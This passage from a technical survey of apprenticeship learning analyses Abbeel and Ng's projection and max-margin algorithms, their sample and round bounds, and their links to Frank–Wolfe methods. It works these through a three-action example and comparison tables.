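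The grid experiments compared feature matching with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeats the expert's action in each cell where it has seen one and moves at random elsewhere. The other two use one rule for each block of cells. One draws actions with the expert's observed frequencies in that block, and the other always takes the expert's most frequent action there. Averaged over 20 grids, feature matching came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. The block-based methods did better than cell-by-cell copying when there were few demonstrations, but they never reached the expert's performance because one rule per block is too crude. Feature matching needed even fewer demonstrations when the learner knew in advance which blocks carried a reward.

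For 64 features and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, the theorem gives 100,452 demonstrations, about where the plot's horizontal axis ends. This number understates the gap between theory and experiment because it allows a large error. On a typical grid, about six blocks carry a reward, and the largest of their weights is about 0.3 after rescaling. With γ = 0.99, the expert's total reward is therefore at most about 30, so an error of ε = 10 is at least a third of it. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the expert's total, the theorem would require about 1.1 million demonstrations.

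The grid is an easy case. Only one feature can be on at a time, which alone lowers the sufficient number of demonstrations to 2,983. The expert is optimal and probably spends most of its time in a few rewarded blocks or on the way to them, so a handful of trajectories is enough to show which blocks matter.

Abbeel and Ng's scoring also favored feature matching. They reported the value, under the true reward, of the best policy in the set that the algorithm returned. The theorem covers the mixture of these policies, and the best policy in a mixture always does at least as well as the mixture itself. A user who doesn't know the reward would have to find that policy by inspection. Feature matching also had the exact transition probabilities and a description of the reward in 64 features, while cell-by-cell copying had neither.

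### Bounds for a policy already learned

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) takes a given set of demonstrations and a policy, and bounds how much worse that policy performs than the best policy under the expert's unknown reward. A robot could then ask for more demonstrations until the bound is low enough.

Brown and Niekum's baseline is the largest entry of the difference between µ̂_E and the policy's feature expectations. If the expert is optimal and the estimate is exact, the policy cannot lose more than this. They object that the reward behind this worst case may be extremely unlikely given what the expert did. Their alternative assumes that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c·Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and c measures how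 reliably the expert prefers better actions. Together with a prior over the reward weights, this gives a posterior distribution. The method draws many weight vectors from the posterior, solves the planning problem for each, and sorts the resulting losses. With 1,000 draws, the 961st smallest loss is a 95% confidence upper bound on the 95th percentile of the loss under the posterior.

In the three-action example, suppose that five of ten demonstrations show A and five show B, and we want to evaluate the policy that always chooses A. The feature-count bound is 4.5. The policy's loss reaches this bound if the reward puts all its weight on the second feature, but then the expert's five choices of A were all serious mistakes. More demonstrations in the same proportions would not change the bound. With c = 1 and a uniform prior over weights with |w₁| + |w₂| = 1, the loss is below about 1.1 with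 posterior probability 95%. After twenty demonstrations split the same way, that 95% limit falls to about 0.75. If the true weights are w = (½, ½), the policy loses nothing.

On a grid navigation task and a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum report tighter and more accurate bounds than the baseline. They also say that their bound needs several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. However, their guarantee is different because it excludes the worst 5% of the posterior and depends on the model of the expert. In the example, assuming c = 10 instead of 1 would reduce the loss from 1.1 to 0.11 with the same ten demonstrations. On the other hand, their bound does not require an optimal expert or complete demonstrations.

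### Imitation without a linear reward

The comparison so far has mostly assumed a short list of reward features. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) study what a learner can do without one in episodes of H steps. If the expert is deterministic, copying its actions wherever possible gives an average loss of order |S|H²/m after m demonstrations. In the worst case, no learner that starts without the transition probabilities can improve on this, even if it can ask the expert what to do in every state it reaches. The loss grows with H² because a learner that enters an unfamiliar state may not recover before the episode ends.

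Knowing the transitions helps because the learner can then plan its behaviour in unfamiliar states. Rajaraman and colleagues copy the expert exactly in states that the demonstrations cover, and choose the other actions so that the resulting state distribution is close to the expert's. This hybrid reduces the loss to order |S|H^(3/2)/m, and no method can get below order |S|H/m. For the 16,384-cell grid with H = 100 and a loss of 10, copying takes on the order of 16 million demonstrations and the hybrid 1.6 million, while the lower bound is about 160,000. These figures ignore constant factors, so only large differences between them and Abbeel and Ng's 100,452 are meaningful. All three grow in proportion to the number of cells, unlike Abbeel and Ng's feature-based figure.

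When the expert chooses at random, copying achieves almost the same 1/m rate, with an extra factor of log m. This is consistent with the coin-flip argument because Rajaraman and colleagues bound the average loss over all the sets of demonstrations the learner might receive, so lucky and unlucky sets cancel. In the three-action example, a learner that repeats the action from one demonstration has an average loss of zero, because it is as likely to end up with A as the expert is to choose A. But in any particular case it always repeats A or always repeats B, and may lose 4.5. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability still takes about 50 demonstrations.

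Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, do not require known transitions, practice in the environment or any restriction on the expert. They assume instead that the action values Q of every policy are linear in d known features. Their method uses the fact that the gap between expert and learner can be computed from the states the expert visits. In each of these states, the expert's action is compared with the learner's choice using the learner's own action values. The average difference is the gap, up to a factor of 1−γ. The learner therefore only has to compare the features of two actions in recorded states, without predicting where its own actions would lead.

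On the order of d/((1−γ)⁴ε²) demonstrations are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d equal to k, this is larger than Abbeel and Ng's bound by a factor of order 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The assumption is also often harder to satisfy than the assumption of a linear reward. In the grid, a cell in an unrewarded block is worth more if it is next to a rewarded block than if it is on the far side, so features that only identify the block cannot represent the action values. One feature for each state-action pair always works, but then d is 65,536.

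Moulin and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only 7 features. One expert had a simple policy with 7 parameters, and the other was a neural network trained to imitate the first. Their method did well with both experts, while behavioural cloning did much worse with the network, even though it searched a class of policies that contained that expert. They point out that the opposite case, a simple policy in a complicated environment, is not unusual, and that cloning should do better there.

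Choosing where the expert demonstrates can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner pick the start state of each demonstration to learn as much as possible about where its current policy is wrong. The paper assumes known transitions, a prior over rewards, and an expert who follows Brown and Niekum's model with a reliability (here called β) that the learner knows. Until the learner's policy is good enough, the best query yields at least a certain amount of information. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, this limits the expected number of queries.

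For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the theorem's upper bound is about 1.5 trillion queries. On random 10 by 10 grids with β = 4 and two possible start states, a variant of the method that gives more weight to states the learner's policy visits often reached a policy with ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries. Each query asked for the expert's action in one state. The theorem covers only the unweighted version, which performed worse in that test. Still, a gap of ten orders of magnitude suggests that the theorem is useful for proving that learning eventually succeeds, but not for planning how many queries to make.

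The following table compares the assumptions and gives the sufficient number of demonstrations for a loss of ε, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

| Result | What the learner knows | Expert | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | transitions, k reward features | any | k/((1−γ)²ε²) |
| Syed and Schapire's 2007 algorithm | transitions, k reward features | any | ln k/((1−γ)²ε²) |
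| Rajaraman and colleagues, copying | states and actions only | deterministic | \|S\|H²/ε, average loss |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, hybrid | transitions | deterministic | \|S\|H^(3/2)/ε, average loss |
| Moulin and colleagues | d features linear in all action values | any | d/((1−γ)⁴ε²), average loss |
| *Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* | finite reward class, one-step task | any | log\|R\|/ε² |
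| *Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* | finite reward class, one-step task | optimal | log\|R\|/ε |
| Bajgar and colleagues | transitions, prior over rewards, β | noisy, prefers better actions | \|S\|²\|A\|⁷/(δβ²(1−γ)²ε²), chosen queries |

The bounds for linear rewards also depend on the size of the weights. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 in every state, whereas the condition |w₁| + … + |w_k| ≤ 1 limits the absolute values of the rewards in the grid's 64 blocks to a total of 1. If ten blocks instead each have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the Euclidean length of w is √10, so Abbeel and Ng's bound for ε(1−γ) = 0.1 rises tenfold, to about a million demonstrations. The bound for Syed and Schapire's 2007 algorithm depends on the sum of the weights, which is now 10. It rises a hundredfold, from 14,126 to about 1.4 million, and becomes the larger of the two.

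## The projection and max-margin algorithms, step by step

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for finding a mixture of policies whose feature expectations are close to µ_E, or to its estimate. Both get the policies by running a planner with a different reward in each round.

The projection algorithm keeps a single vector µ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture of policies:

1. Pick any policy π₀ and set µ̄ = µ(π₀).
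2. Set w = µ_E − µ̄. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
3. Compute a best response π, meaning an optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s).
4. Compute its feature expectations µ(π).
5. Compute the step size α = w·(µ(π) − µ̄) / ‖µ(π) − µ̄‖², replace µ̄ by µ̄ + α(µ(π) − µ̄), and go back to step 2.

The max-margin algorithm keeps a list of all the policies found so far:

1. Pick any policy π₀, compute µ(π₀) and put it on the list.
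2. Among all w of length at most 1, find the one that makes the smallest of the numbers w·(µ_E − µ(πⱼ)), taken over the list, as large as possible. Call that largest value t. If t is at most ε, stop.
3. Compute a best response π for the reward w·φ(s).
4. Compute µ(π), add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

In both versions, steps 3 and 4 take nearly all the computation. Syed and Schapire note that solving k systems of linear equations, one per feature, gives a policy's exact feature expectations. The length of w doesn't affect planning, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

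### The projection update

The algorithm projects µ_E onto the line through the old average, µ̄, and the new policy's vector. This projection becomes the new average. If µ_E is achievable, the projection lies between the two points, so the new average is a mixture of them. The projection lies on the sphere whose diameter joins µ̄ and µ_E, because the lines from it to µ̄ and µ_E meet at a right angle. The new policy is a best response to w, so it earns at least as much as the expert under w, and its vector lies on or beyond the plane that touches the sphere at µ_E. The line from µ̄ therefore reaches the projection no later than it reaches the new vector.

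The formula may overshoot if the estimated target lies outside the achievable set. Suppose there is one feature, no policy collects more than 5 of it on average, and a lucky set of demonstrations averages 5.2. Starting from a policy that collects 0, the step size α is 1.04, which would give the starting policy a probability of −0.04. Zahavy and colleagues limit α to the range from 0 to 1 for this reason.

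They also show that the method is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm from 1956, which minimises a smooth function over a convex set by repeatedly optimising a linear one. Here the function is half the squared distance to µ_E, and w is its negative gradient. They find the name "projection algorithm" somewhat ironic, since the method projects µ_E onto one line at a time and never onto the achievable set.

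Brierley, Navascués and Vértesi (2016), in *Convex separation from convex optimization for large-scale problems*, use the same update, which they attribute to Gilbert (1966), to test whether correlations measured in quantum physics could come from a classical model. The classical correlations form a polytope whose corners are deterministic strategies, again too many to list. A routine that finds the best strategy for given weights replaces the planner.

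### The run on three actions

In the three-action example, policies A, B and C have the vectors (9, 0), (0, 9) and (0, 0), and µ_E = (4.5, 4.5). If the projection algorithm starts at C, then µ̄ = (0, 0) and its distance to µ_E is 6.36.

The weights are w = (4.5, 4.5). Policies A and B both earn 40.5 under this reward, and C earns 0. We break the tie in favour of A. The step size is 40.5/81 = ½, so the average moves halfway to A and reaches (4.5, 0).

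The mixture now matches the expert on the first feature and has none of the second, so w = (0, 4.5) and B is the best response. B minus the average is (−4.5, 9), which gives a step size of 40.5/101.25 = 2/5. The average moves to (2.7, 3.6).

This move lowered the first feature's total and raised the second's, so the weights are now (1.8, 0.9). With these weights, policy A earns 16.2 and B earns 8.1, so the average moves 8.1/52.65 = 2/13 of the way towards A, to (3.67, 3.05).

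In each round, a step of size α multiplies every existing mixture probability by 1 − α and assigns probability α to the new policy. Zahavy and colleagues add this update, which Abbeel and Ng's statement of the algorithm omits.

| Update | w | Best response | Step size | New average | Distance to µ_E | Probabilities of C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | (0, 0) | 6.36 | 1, 0, 0 |
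| 1 | (4.5, 4.5) | A | 1/2 | (4.5, 0) | 4.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| 2 | (0, 4.5) | B | 2/5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 2.01 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |
| 3 | (1.8, 0.9) | A | 2/13 | (3.67, 3.05) | 1.67 | 0.25, 0.41, 0.34 |

The probability of C after the third update is ½ · 3/5 · 11/13 = 33/130, or about 0.25. The probability of A is the same 33/130, left over from the first update, plus 2/13 from the third. As a check, multiplying the probabilities of A and B by 9 gives 3.67 and 3.05.

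C is now the main obstacle to getting closer to µ_E. The expert never uses it and the planner never returns it again, but each round only multiplies its probability by 1 − α, and the steps are getting shorter. With a quarter of the probability on C, the average is at least 1.62 from µ_E, however the rest is distributed. It takes a total of ten updates to bring the distance below 1. Zahavy and colleagues speed up convergence with steps that remove probability directly from such policies.

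### The max-margin step as a support vector machine

In the max-margin algorithm, t is the distance from µ_E to the convex hull of the vectors on the list. Let p be the point of the hull nearest to µ_E, and let w be the unit vector pointing from p to µ_E. No listed vector lies further than p in the direction w, since otherwise moving p towards it would bring p closer to µ_E. The expert therefore beats every listed policy by at least ‖µ_E − p‖ under w. No other admissible w gives a larger margin, because p is a weighted average of the listed vectors and the expert's lead over p is at most ‖µ_E − p‖.

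A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two labelled sets of points by the hyperplane with the widest gap on either side. Abbeel and Ng point out that step 2 is an SVM problem in which µ_E is the only point with label +1 and the learner's policies all have label −1. The vector w is perpendicular to the separating hyperplane. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* (Bennett and Bredensteiner, 2000) proves that, in general, finding the widest gap between two separable sets is equivalent to finding the closest points of their convex hulls.

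"Margin" has two meanings here. The SVM hyperplane cuts the segment between the closest points in half, so the SVM margin is half the distance between the hulls, as Gupta (2026) states in *Guarded Block Transfers for Polytope Distance*. Abbeel and Ng's t is the whole distance. For instance, when the list contains C and A, the nearest point to µ_E is (4.5, 0) and t = 4.5, while the separating line is horizontal at height 2.25.

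Step 2 is a quadratic program because it combines linear constraints with a limit on the Euclidean length of w, which involves squaring the weights. If the limit applied to the sum of the absolute weights instead, as Abbeel and Ng require for the true reward, a linear program would be enough.

On the three-action example, the max-margin algorithm starts like the projection algorithm. With only C on the list, w points along (1, 1), t is 6.36, and the tie goes to A. With C and A on the list, w = (0, 1), t is 4.5, and the planner returns B. The list now contains all three corners of the triangle. Since µ_E lies in the triangle, no hyperplane separates it from the list, so t is 0 and the algorithm stops. The nearest point to µ_E in the triangle is µ_E itself, which is matched by a mixture with probability ½ on A, ½ on B and 0 on C.

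### One average or the whole list

After two best responses, both algorithms have A, B and C to mix. The max-margin algorithm now matches the expert exactly, while the projection algorithm is still 2.01 away. The projection algorithm can only mix B with the average (4.5, 0), in which C and A have equal shares, so it cannot reduce C's probability without also reducing A's. The max-margin algorithm recomputes all the probabilities in every round, so it can set C's to zero immediately.

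Brierley and colleagues test a compromise that stores the last few points returned by the optimisation routine and finds the best mixture of these and the current average. For a rectangle, they report that storing two points reduces the number of rounds to a constant. Two points are also enough in the three-action example, because the hull of A, B and (4.5, 0) contains µ_E. They avoid storing many more points than they need because the mixing problem in each round would take longer to solve. This matters less in apprenticeship learning, where solving a quadratic program over a few dozen policies takes little time compared with planning on a grid of 16,384 cells.

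The max-margin algorithm chooses all the probabilities afresh each round, but this doesn't always save rounds. For a given list of vectors, the max-margin point is at least as close to µ_E as any running average of them. But a different point gives a different w, which may lead the planner to a different policy, so the advantage can disappear over several rounds. On Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grids, averaged over 40 runs with µ_E known exactly, the two algorithms converged at similar speeds, and the projection algorithm did slightly better.

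A user of the projection algorithm can also recover mixture probabilities at the end. Abbeel and Ng do this with the quadratic program

minimise ‖µ_E − Σⱼ λⱼµ(πⱼ)‖² over λⱼ ≥ 0 with Σⱼ λⱼ = 1.

The result is never further from µ_E than the running average, because the running average is one of the candidates, and it can be much closer. If we stop the projection run after two updates and solve this program for C, A and B, we match µ_E exactly, while the run only approaches it. Updating the probabilities during the run makes a quadratic-program solver unnecessary, but solving the program occasionally may reduce the number of planning problems we have to solve. Either way, the user has to store the policies themselves to run the mixture.

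Abbeel and Ng also let a person choose a policy from the list. If t is at most ε, then for every admissible reward, at least one listed policy falls short of the expert by at most ε. In their driving experiments, they ran 30 rounds and selected a policy by inspection.

### The weights are search directions

The w found in step 2 is only a search direction, although Abbeel and Ng describe the step as an attempt to guess the expert's reward. The projection algorithm gives a feature a positive weight whenever the expert collects more of it than the current mixture does, whether or not the expert wants it.

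In the hand-worked run, the second update uses w = (0, 4.5). If the true weights are (1, 0), this w rewards only the worthless feature. If the true weights are (−½, −½), every w in the run has the wrong sign. The matching argument still holds in both cases. With true weights of (−½, −½), the mixture after the third update earns −3.36 and the expert earns −4.5. The difference of 1.14 is less than 1.67, the distance between their feature expectations. The next w would be (0.83, 1.45), so the feature with the larger weight in the third update would have the smaller weight in the fourth.

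The weights from real runs also make only partial sense as preferences. The demonstrator of the "nice" driving style preferred the right lane to the middle lane, the middle lane to the left lane, and any lane to driving off the road. The weights behind the selected policy are 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left, so they barely favour the middle lane over the left. They penalise driving off the road on the left (−0.0439) about twelve times as heavily as on the right (−0.0035), although the demonstrator's stated preferences don't distinguish between the two sides. The demonstrator spent about 7% of the drive off the road on the right and none off the road on the left.

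### A classifier against an imitator

Paul Christiano, in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on his AI control blog, interprets the max-margin algorithm as a zero-sum game between an imitator and a classifier, where any gain for the imitator is an equal loss for the classifier. The SVM produces a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy the learner has tried. The planner then searches for a policy that this classifier labels as the expert. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier's score a reward.

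The classifier has to take past policies into account. Suppose it separates the expert only from the latest policy, and that policy is A. The weights are then µ_E − µ(A) = (−4.5, 4.5), and the best response is B. The weights for B are (4.5, −4.5), and the best response is A. The planner alternates between A and B forever, and each is 6.36 from the expert. Christiano warns of this kind of loop. The max-margin algorithm avoids it by keeping the full list of past policies, and the projection algorithm avoids it by comparing the expert with an average of them.

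Christiano's post also describes a case where the contest can go wrong. In a video game, the human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The classifier may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human, and a learner trained to pursue stars may then score very few points. He suggests that the human stop collecting stars and demonstrate again. The projection algorithm's mixture is less vulnerable than a single policy would be. Suppose the expert's totals are 5 for points and 1 for stars, and the learner can reach any points total from 0 to 9 but no stars. Once the mixture's average is (5, 0), the weights are (0, 1), so all policies tie and the planner may return one that scores no points. The step size towards that policy is zero, so the mixture keeps its 5 points. However, the distance to the expert remains 1, so the algorithm never stops if ε is less than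 1.

In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) write the contest as a single formula. The largest difference in expected score that any linear classifier of length at most 1 can find between learner and expert equals the Euclidean distance between their feature expectations. When that distance is small, every such classifier gives the two nearly the same expected score, but they may still visit different states. If the example had a fourth action leading to an absorbing state with features (½, ½), a policy that took it would have the vector (4.5, 4.5) and match the expert perfectly, yet it would visit a state that the expert never enters.

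Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, object that linear classes often fail to produce expert-like behaviour without very carefully designed features. They instead match the distribution of states and actions, using a method modelled on generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce samples that a classifier cannot tell from real data. Such a classifier could detect the fourth action immediately.

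As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the training loop, the classifier learns from the trajectories of the expert and the updated policy, with no list of earlier policies. On the three-action example, computing a full best response each round under such a scheme would make the learner alternate between A and B again. The linear-cost method that Ho and Ermon build on instead takes a small step from the current stochastic policy each round and limits how much the action probabilities can change.

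## Why the projection algorithm converges, and how fast

On the three-action example, the projection algorithm needs ten updates to get within 1 of µ_E. Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 bounds the number of rounds for every decision process with k features between 0 and 1, however many states it has. The proof first shows that each round shrinks the distance to the target µ̂_E by at least a certain factor. It assumes that µ̂_E is achievable, which is always true when the learner knows µ_E exactly.

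### Progress in one round

Let d be the length of w = µ̂_E − µ̄, the vector from the current average µ̄ to µ̂_E. The best response π maximises w·µ over the achievable set. Since µ̂_E belongs to that set, w·µ(π) ≥ w·µ̂_E. Measured from µ̄ in the direction of w, µ̂_E is therefore at distance d and µ(π) is at some distance a ≥ d.

The vector µ(π) usually lies off to one side as well. Let b be its distance from the line through µ̄ and µ̂_E. The line from µ̄ to µ(π) then makes an angle θ with w, where sin θ = b/√(a² + b²). The algorithm moves to the point on this line nearest to µ̂_E, which leaves a distance of d sin θ. Hence

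new distance = d · b/√(a² + b²) ≤ d · R/√(R² + d²), with R = √k/(1−γ).

The inequality replaces a with the smaller number d and b with the larger number R, and both changes increase the fraction. R is at least b because b is at most the distance from µ(π) to µ̂_E, and both vectors lie in a cube with side 1/(1−γ), whose diagonal is R.

In the first round of the three-action run, a and b are both 6.36, so the distance falls by a factor of √2, from 6.36 to 4.5. The lemma guarantees only a fall to 5.80, because it uses R = 14.14.

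Abbeel and Ng state the lemma with k where it should have √k. They bound the length of a feature expectation vector by k/(1−γ), which is correct but looser than necessary. In proving their theorem, they first use the factor with k and then switch to √k without comment. The rate stated in the theorem requires √k. With k, the bound on the number of rounds would grow as k², making it ten times larger for ten features.

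### From one round to a number of rounds

As long as d is larger than ε, each round multiplies it by at most R/√(R² + ε²). The first distance is at most R, so after n rounds

d ≤ R · (R/√(R² + ε²))ⁿ.

This is at most ε once

n ≥ ln(R/ε) / (½ ln(1 + ε²/R²)).

When ε is small compared with R, the denominator is close to ε²/(2R²), so n is about 2(R²/ε²) ln(R/ε). Substituting R = √k/(1−γ) gives Theorem 1: both of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms stop after at most

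O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) )

rounds. The max-margin algorithm has the same guarantee because it moves to the nearest point in the hull of everything found so far, and this hull contains the point that the lemma uses.

The logarithm is unnecessary. It appears because the proof applies the shrinking factor for distance ε, the weakest one, to every round, although early rounds start much further away and make faster progress. If we square the lemma's inequality and invert both sides, we get

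1/(new distance)² ≥ 1/d² + 1/R².

So 1/d² starts at 1/R² or more and grows by at least 1/R² in every round. After n rounds it is at least (n + 1)/R², which means that d ≤ R/√(n + 1), and

n = R²/ε² = k/((1−γ)²ε²)

rounds are enough. For k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is 1,000 rounds, whereas the explicit formula behind Theorem 1 gives about 6,900.

For these values R is 31.6, so the distance has to halve about five times. By the sharper argument, the first halving takes at most 3 rounds, the second 12, the third 48, the fourth 192 and the fifth 768. The last halving accounts for three quarters of that total, so a user who can accept twice the error avoids most of the rounds. The original proof allows about 1,390 rounds for each halving.

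A learner that works from demonstrations usually allows half of ε for the error in µ̂_E, so it must get within ε/2 of µ̂_E. This raises the number of rounds from 1,000 to 4,000. The number of states affects how much computation each round takes, but not the number of rounds.

### The Frank–Wolfe algorithm and its older relatives

Zahavy and colleagues remove the logarithm in another way. The projection algorithm is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm applied to h(x) = ½‖x − µ_E‖², so its standard convergence theorem applies. After t rounds, h exceeds its minimum by at most 2R²/(t + 1). The minimum is zero here, so the squared distance is at most 4R²/(t + 1), and about 4,000 rounds are enough in the ten-feature setting.

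The general theorem is four times weaker than the direct argument because it has to cover every smooth convex function. Its proof relies on the quantity

g = w·(µ(π) − µ̄),

the amount by which the best response out-earns the current mixture under w. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2013), in *An Affine Invariant Linear Convergence Analysis for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms*, call this the duality gap. For a general convex function, g is at least as large as the remaining error in h. For squared distance with an achievable target, g is at least d², which is twice the remaining error. One round reduces the squared distance by g²/‖µ(π) − µ̄‖², so a factor of two in g becomes a factor of four in the number of rounds.

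*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) notes that the supplement to Abbeel and Ng's paper already suggested the connection, and credits Zahavy and colleagues with the formal proof.

John von Neumann described this procedure to George Dantzig in 1948 as a way of finding a point of a convex hull close to the origin. According to *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins* (2014), Dantzig proved that it gets within ε in 1/ε² steps, and Gilbert later found essentially the same algorithm independently. The paper also credits Yurii Nesterov with first pointing out that the procedure is a case of Frank–Wolfe. Subtracting µ̂_E from every policy's vector turns apprenticeship learning into von Neumann's problem. Dantzig's bound is for vectors of length 1. If the lengths can be as large as R, the bound becomes R²/ε², which is the bound in Theorem 1 without the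 logarithmic factor.

### A limit on every method that uses a planner

A learner that finds policies only by calling a planner can mix only the policies it has found. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), a survey of Frank–Wolfe algorithms, uses this to derive a lower bound, and its example translates easily into apprenticeship learning. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, each leading to its own absorbing state with its own feature, and the expert picks one uniformly at random. With γ = 0.9, each deterministic policy has a total of 9 for one feature and 0 for the others. µ_E is the average of all these vectors, and the best approximation from m policies is an equal mixture, whose squared distance from µ_E is

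81 · (1/m − 1/1000).

Getting within 1 takes 75 policies, so the learner has to call the planner at least 74 times after the starting policy. The projection algorithm needs exactly 74 calls, because each round adds one new action and the projection happens to weight all the actions equally.

The one-step lemma is nearly exact here. If we replace R by the true distance from µ_E to a corner, about 9.0, the lemma guarantees success within 80 rounds. With R = √k/(1−γ), it guarantees success only within 100,000 rounds, because that value allows for a thousand features being on at once. So when the projection algorithm converges much faster than its bound, much of the difference may come from using too large an R.

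This lower bound applies only to the early rounds. After 999 rounds the algorithm has found all 1,000 policies and matches the expert exactly. For a fixed number of features and a very small ε, the convergence speed depends on where µ_E lies in the achievable set.

### Zigzagging near a face

In the three-action example, µ_E lies on the side of the triangle between A and B. The mixture always contains some of policy C, so the average has to move towards that side to get closer to µ_E. But the planner returns only A or B, and as the average approaches the side, the lines to these two corners run almost parallel to it. Moving far along either line would take the average away from µ_E, so the algorithm alternates short steps towards A and B. Frank–Wolfe researchers call this zigzagging.

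After t updates, the step size approaches 1/(2t) and C's probability approaches 1/(2√t). C has a probability of 15% after ten updates and 1.6% after a thousand. The distance to µ_E is about 3.2/√t, so getting within 0.1 takes about 1,010 updates and getting within 0.01 takes about 101,000. The number of updates therefore grows as 1/ε², as in the upper bound, even though this example has only three policies.

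The same thing happens generally. When µ̂_E = µ_E, a round with step size α reduces the squared distance to µ_E by exactly α²‖µ(π) − µ̄‖². If µ_E is inside a face and not at a corner, every corner is at least some fixed distance c from the average once the average is close to µ_E. The squares of all step sizes after round T therefore add up to at most d_T²/c², where d_T is the distance after T rounds. But the probability of C has to fall to zero, and each round only multiplies it by 1 − α, so the step sizes must have an infinite sum. Steps proportional to 1/t have an infinite sum, and their squares after round T add up to something roughly proportional to 1/T. If d_T² fell much faster than 1/T, the steps would have to shrink so fast that their sum was finite, and some probability would stay on C forever.

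Philip Wolfe observed this slowdown in 1970, and Canon and Cullum published a form of the lower bound in 1968. Pokutta's *Frank-Wolfe Beyond 1/t Convergence* (2026) gives the current statement. If the optimum is inside a face of a polytope, and the algorithm reaches a point off the face with a lower value of h than any corner of the face, then for every η > 0 the error in h is at least of order 1/(t·log^(2+η) t) for infinitely many t. The three-action run meets this condition after its first update, when the average is 4.5 from µ_E and A and B are both 6.36 away.

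The slow rate can occur even with squared distance, which is strongly convex, meaning that it has a minimum amount of curvature. The three-action run shows this directly. Zahavy and colleagues describe Canon and Cullum's result as one about functions that are not strongly convex, but the survey says that Canon and Cullum essentially assume strong convexity. *Lower Bounds for Frank-Wolfe on Strongly Convex Sets* (2026) lists several faster rates for achievable sets with curved boundaries, and says that the older lower bounds do not apply to such sets. These rates do not apply here because the achievable set is a polytope, which has flat sides.

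### Which experts cause it

An optimal expert maximises w*·µ over the achievable set, so µ_E lies on the boundary unless every policy earns the same reward. If several policies are optimal and the expert mixes them, µ_E can be inside a face, as in the example. If only one feature expectation vector is optimal, µ_E is a corner, and the projection algorithm reaches it in finitely many rounds. Mixtures of the other policies stay at least some fixed distance from a corner, so the planner must eventually return a policy whose vector is µ_E. The projection step size is then 1, and the distance drops to zero.

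This may take a very long time in a large problem. If another deterministic policy differs from the expert's only in a state that the process rarely visits, its vector is almost identical to µ_E. The algorithm may have to get closer to µ_E than that vector is before it is guaranteed to find the right corner. When the learner has only an estimate of µ_E, the target is rarely a corner.

An expert is easier to match if no reward makes it optimal, apart from rewards under which all policies tie. Its vector µ_E then lies in the interior of the achievable set, so the set contains a ball of some radius r around µ_E. In every round, the best response therefore lies at least r beyond µ_E in the direction of w, however close the average is to µ_E. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi prove that the distance then shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For example, if the expert picks A, B and C a third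 of the time each, then µ_E = (3, 3), and each later update multiplies the distance by about 0.8. After ten updates the distance is 0.08, compared with 0.96 when µ_E = (4.5, 4.5).

Zigzagging also depends on the step size. Zahavy and colleagues note that a preset sequence of step sizes has the same general guarantee as the projection step. With sizes 2/(t + 2) for t = 0, 1, 2, …, the first step goes all the way to the new policy and discards the starting one. In the three-action example, this removes C immediately. The average then moves back and forth along the side between A and B, and gets within 0.1 of µ_E after 64 updates.

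| Updates | Distance to µ_E = (4.5, 4.5), projection steps | Distance to µ_E = (4.5, 4.5), preset steps | Distance to µ_E = (3, 3), projection steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.01 | 2.12 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.063 | < 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0064 | < 0.000001 |

The comparison favors preset steps, because the projection algorithm's first step would land exactly on µ_E if it started at A instead of C. Still, preset steps reduce the weight of early policies much faster in general. After T rounds with preset steps, a policy that entered in the first round and never reappeared has a weight of 2/(T(T + 1)), whereas C's probability in the projection run falls only as 1/√T.

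*Acceleration of Frank-Wolfe Algorithms with Open-Loop Step-Sizes* (2022) proves that preset steps reduce the error in h at rate 1/t² when the optimum is inside a face. However, the proof assumes strict complementarity, which means that the gradient of h at the optimum must have a strictly smaller inner product with the corners of the face than with any other corner. When µ_E is achievable, as in the table's example, that gradient is zero and all these inner products are equal, so the theorem does not apply. Zahavy and colleagues prefer the projection step because it is known to work better in practice.

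### When the estimate is not achievable

The one-step lemma assumes that the best response earns at least as much under w as µ̂_E would. This is always true if some policy can produce µ̂_E, so a round in which the best response earns less proves that no policy can produce the estimate.

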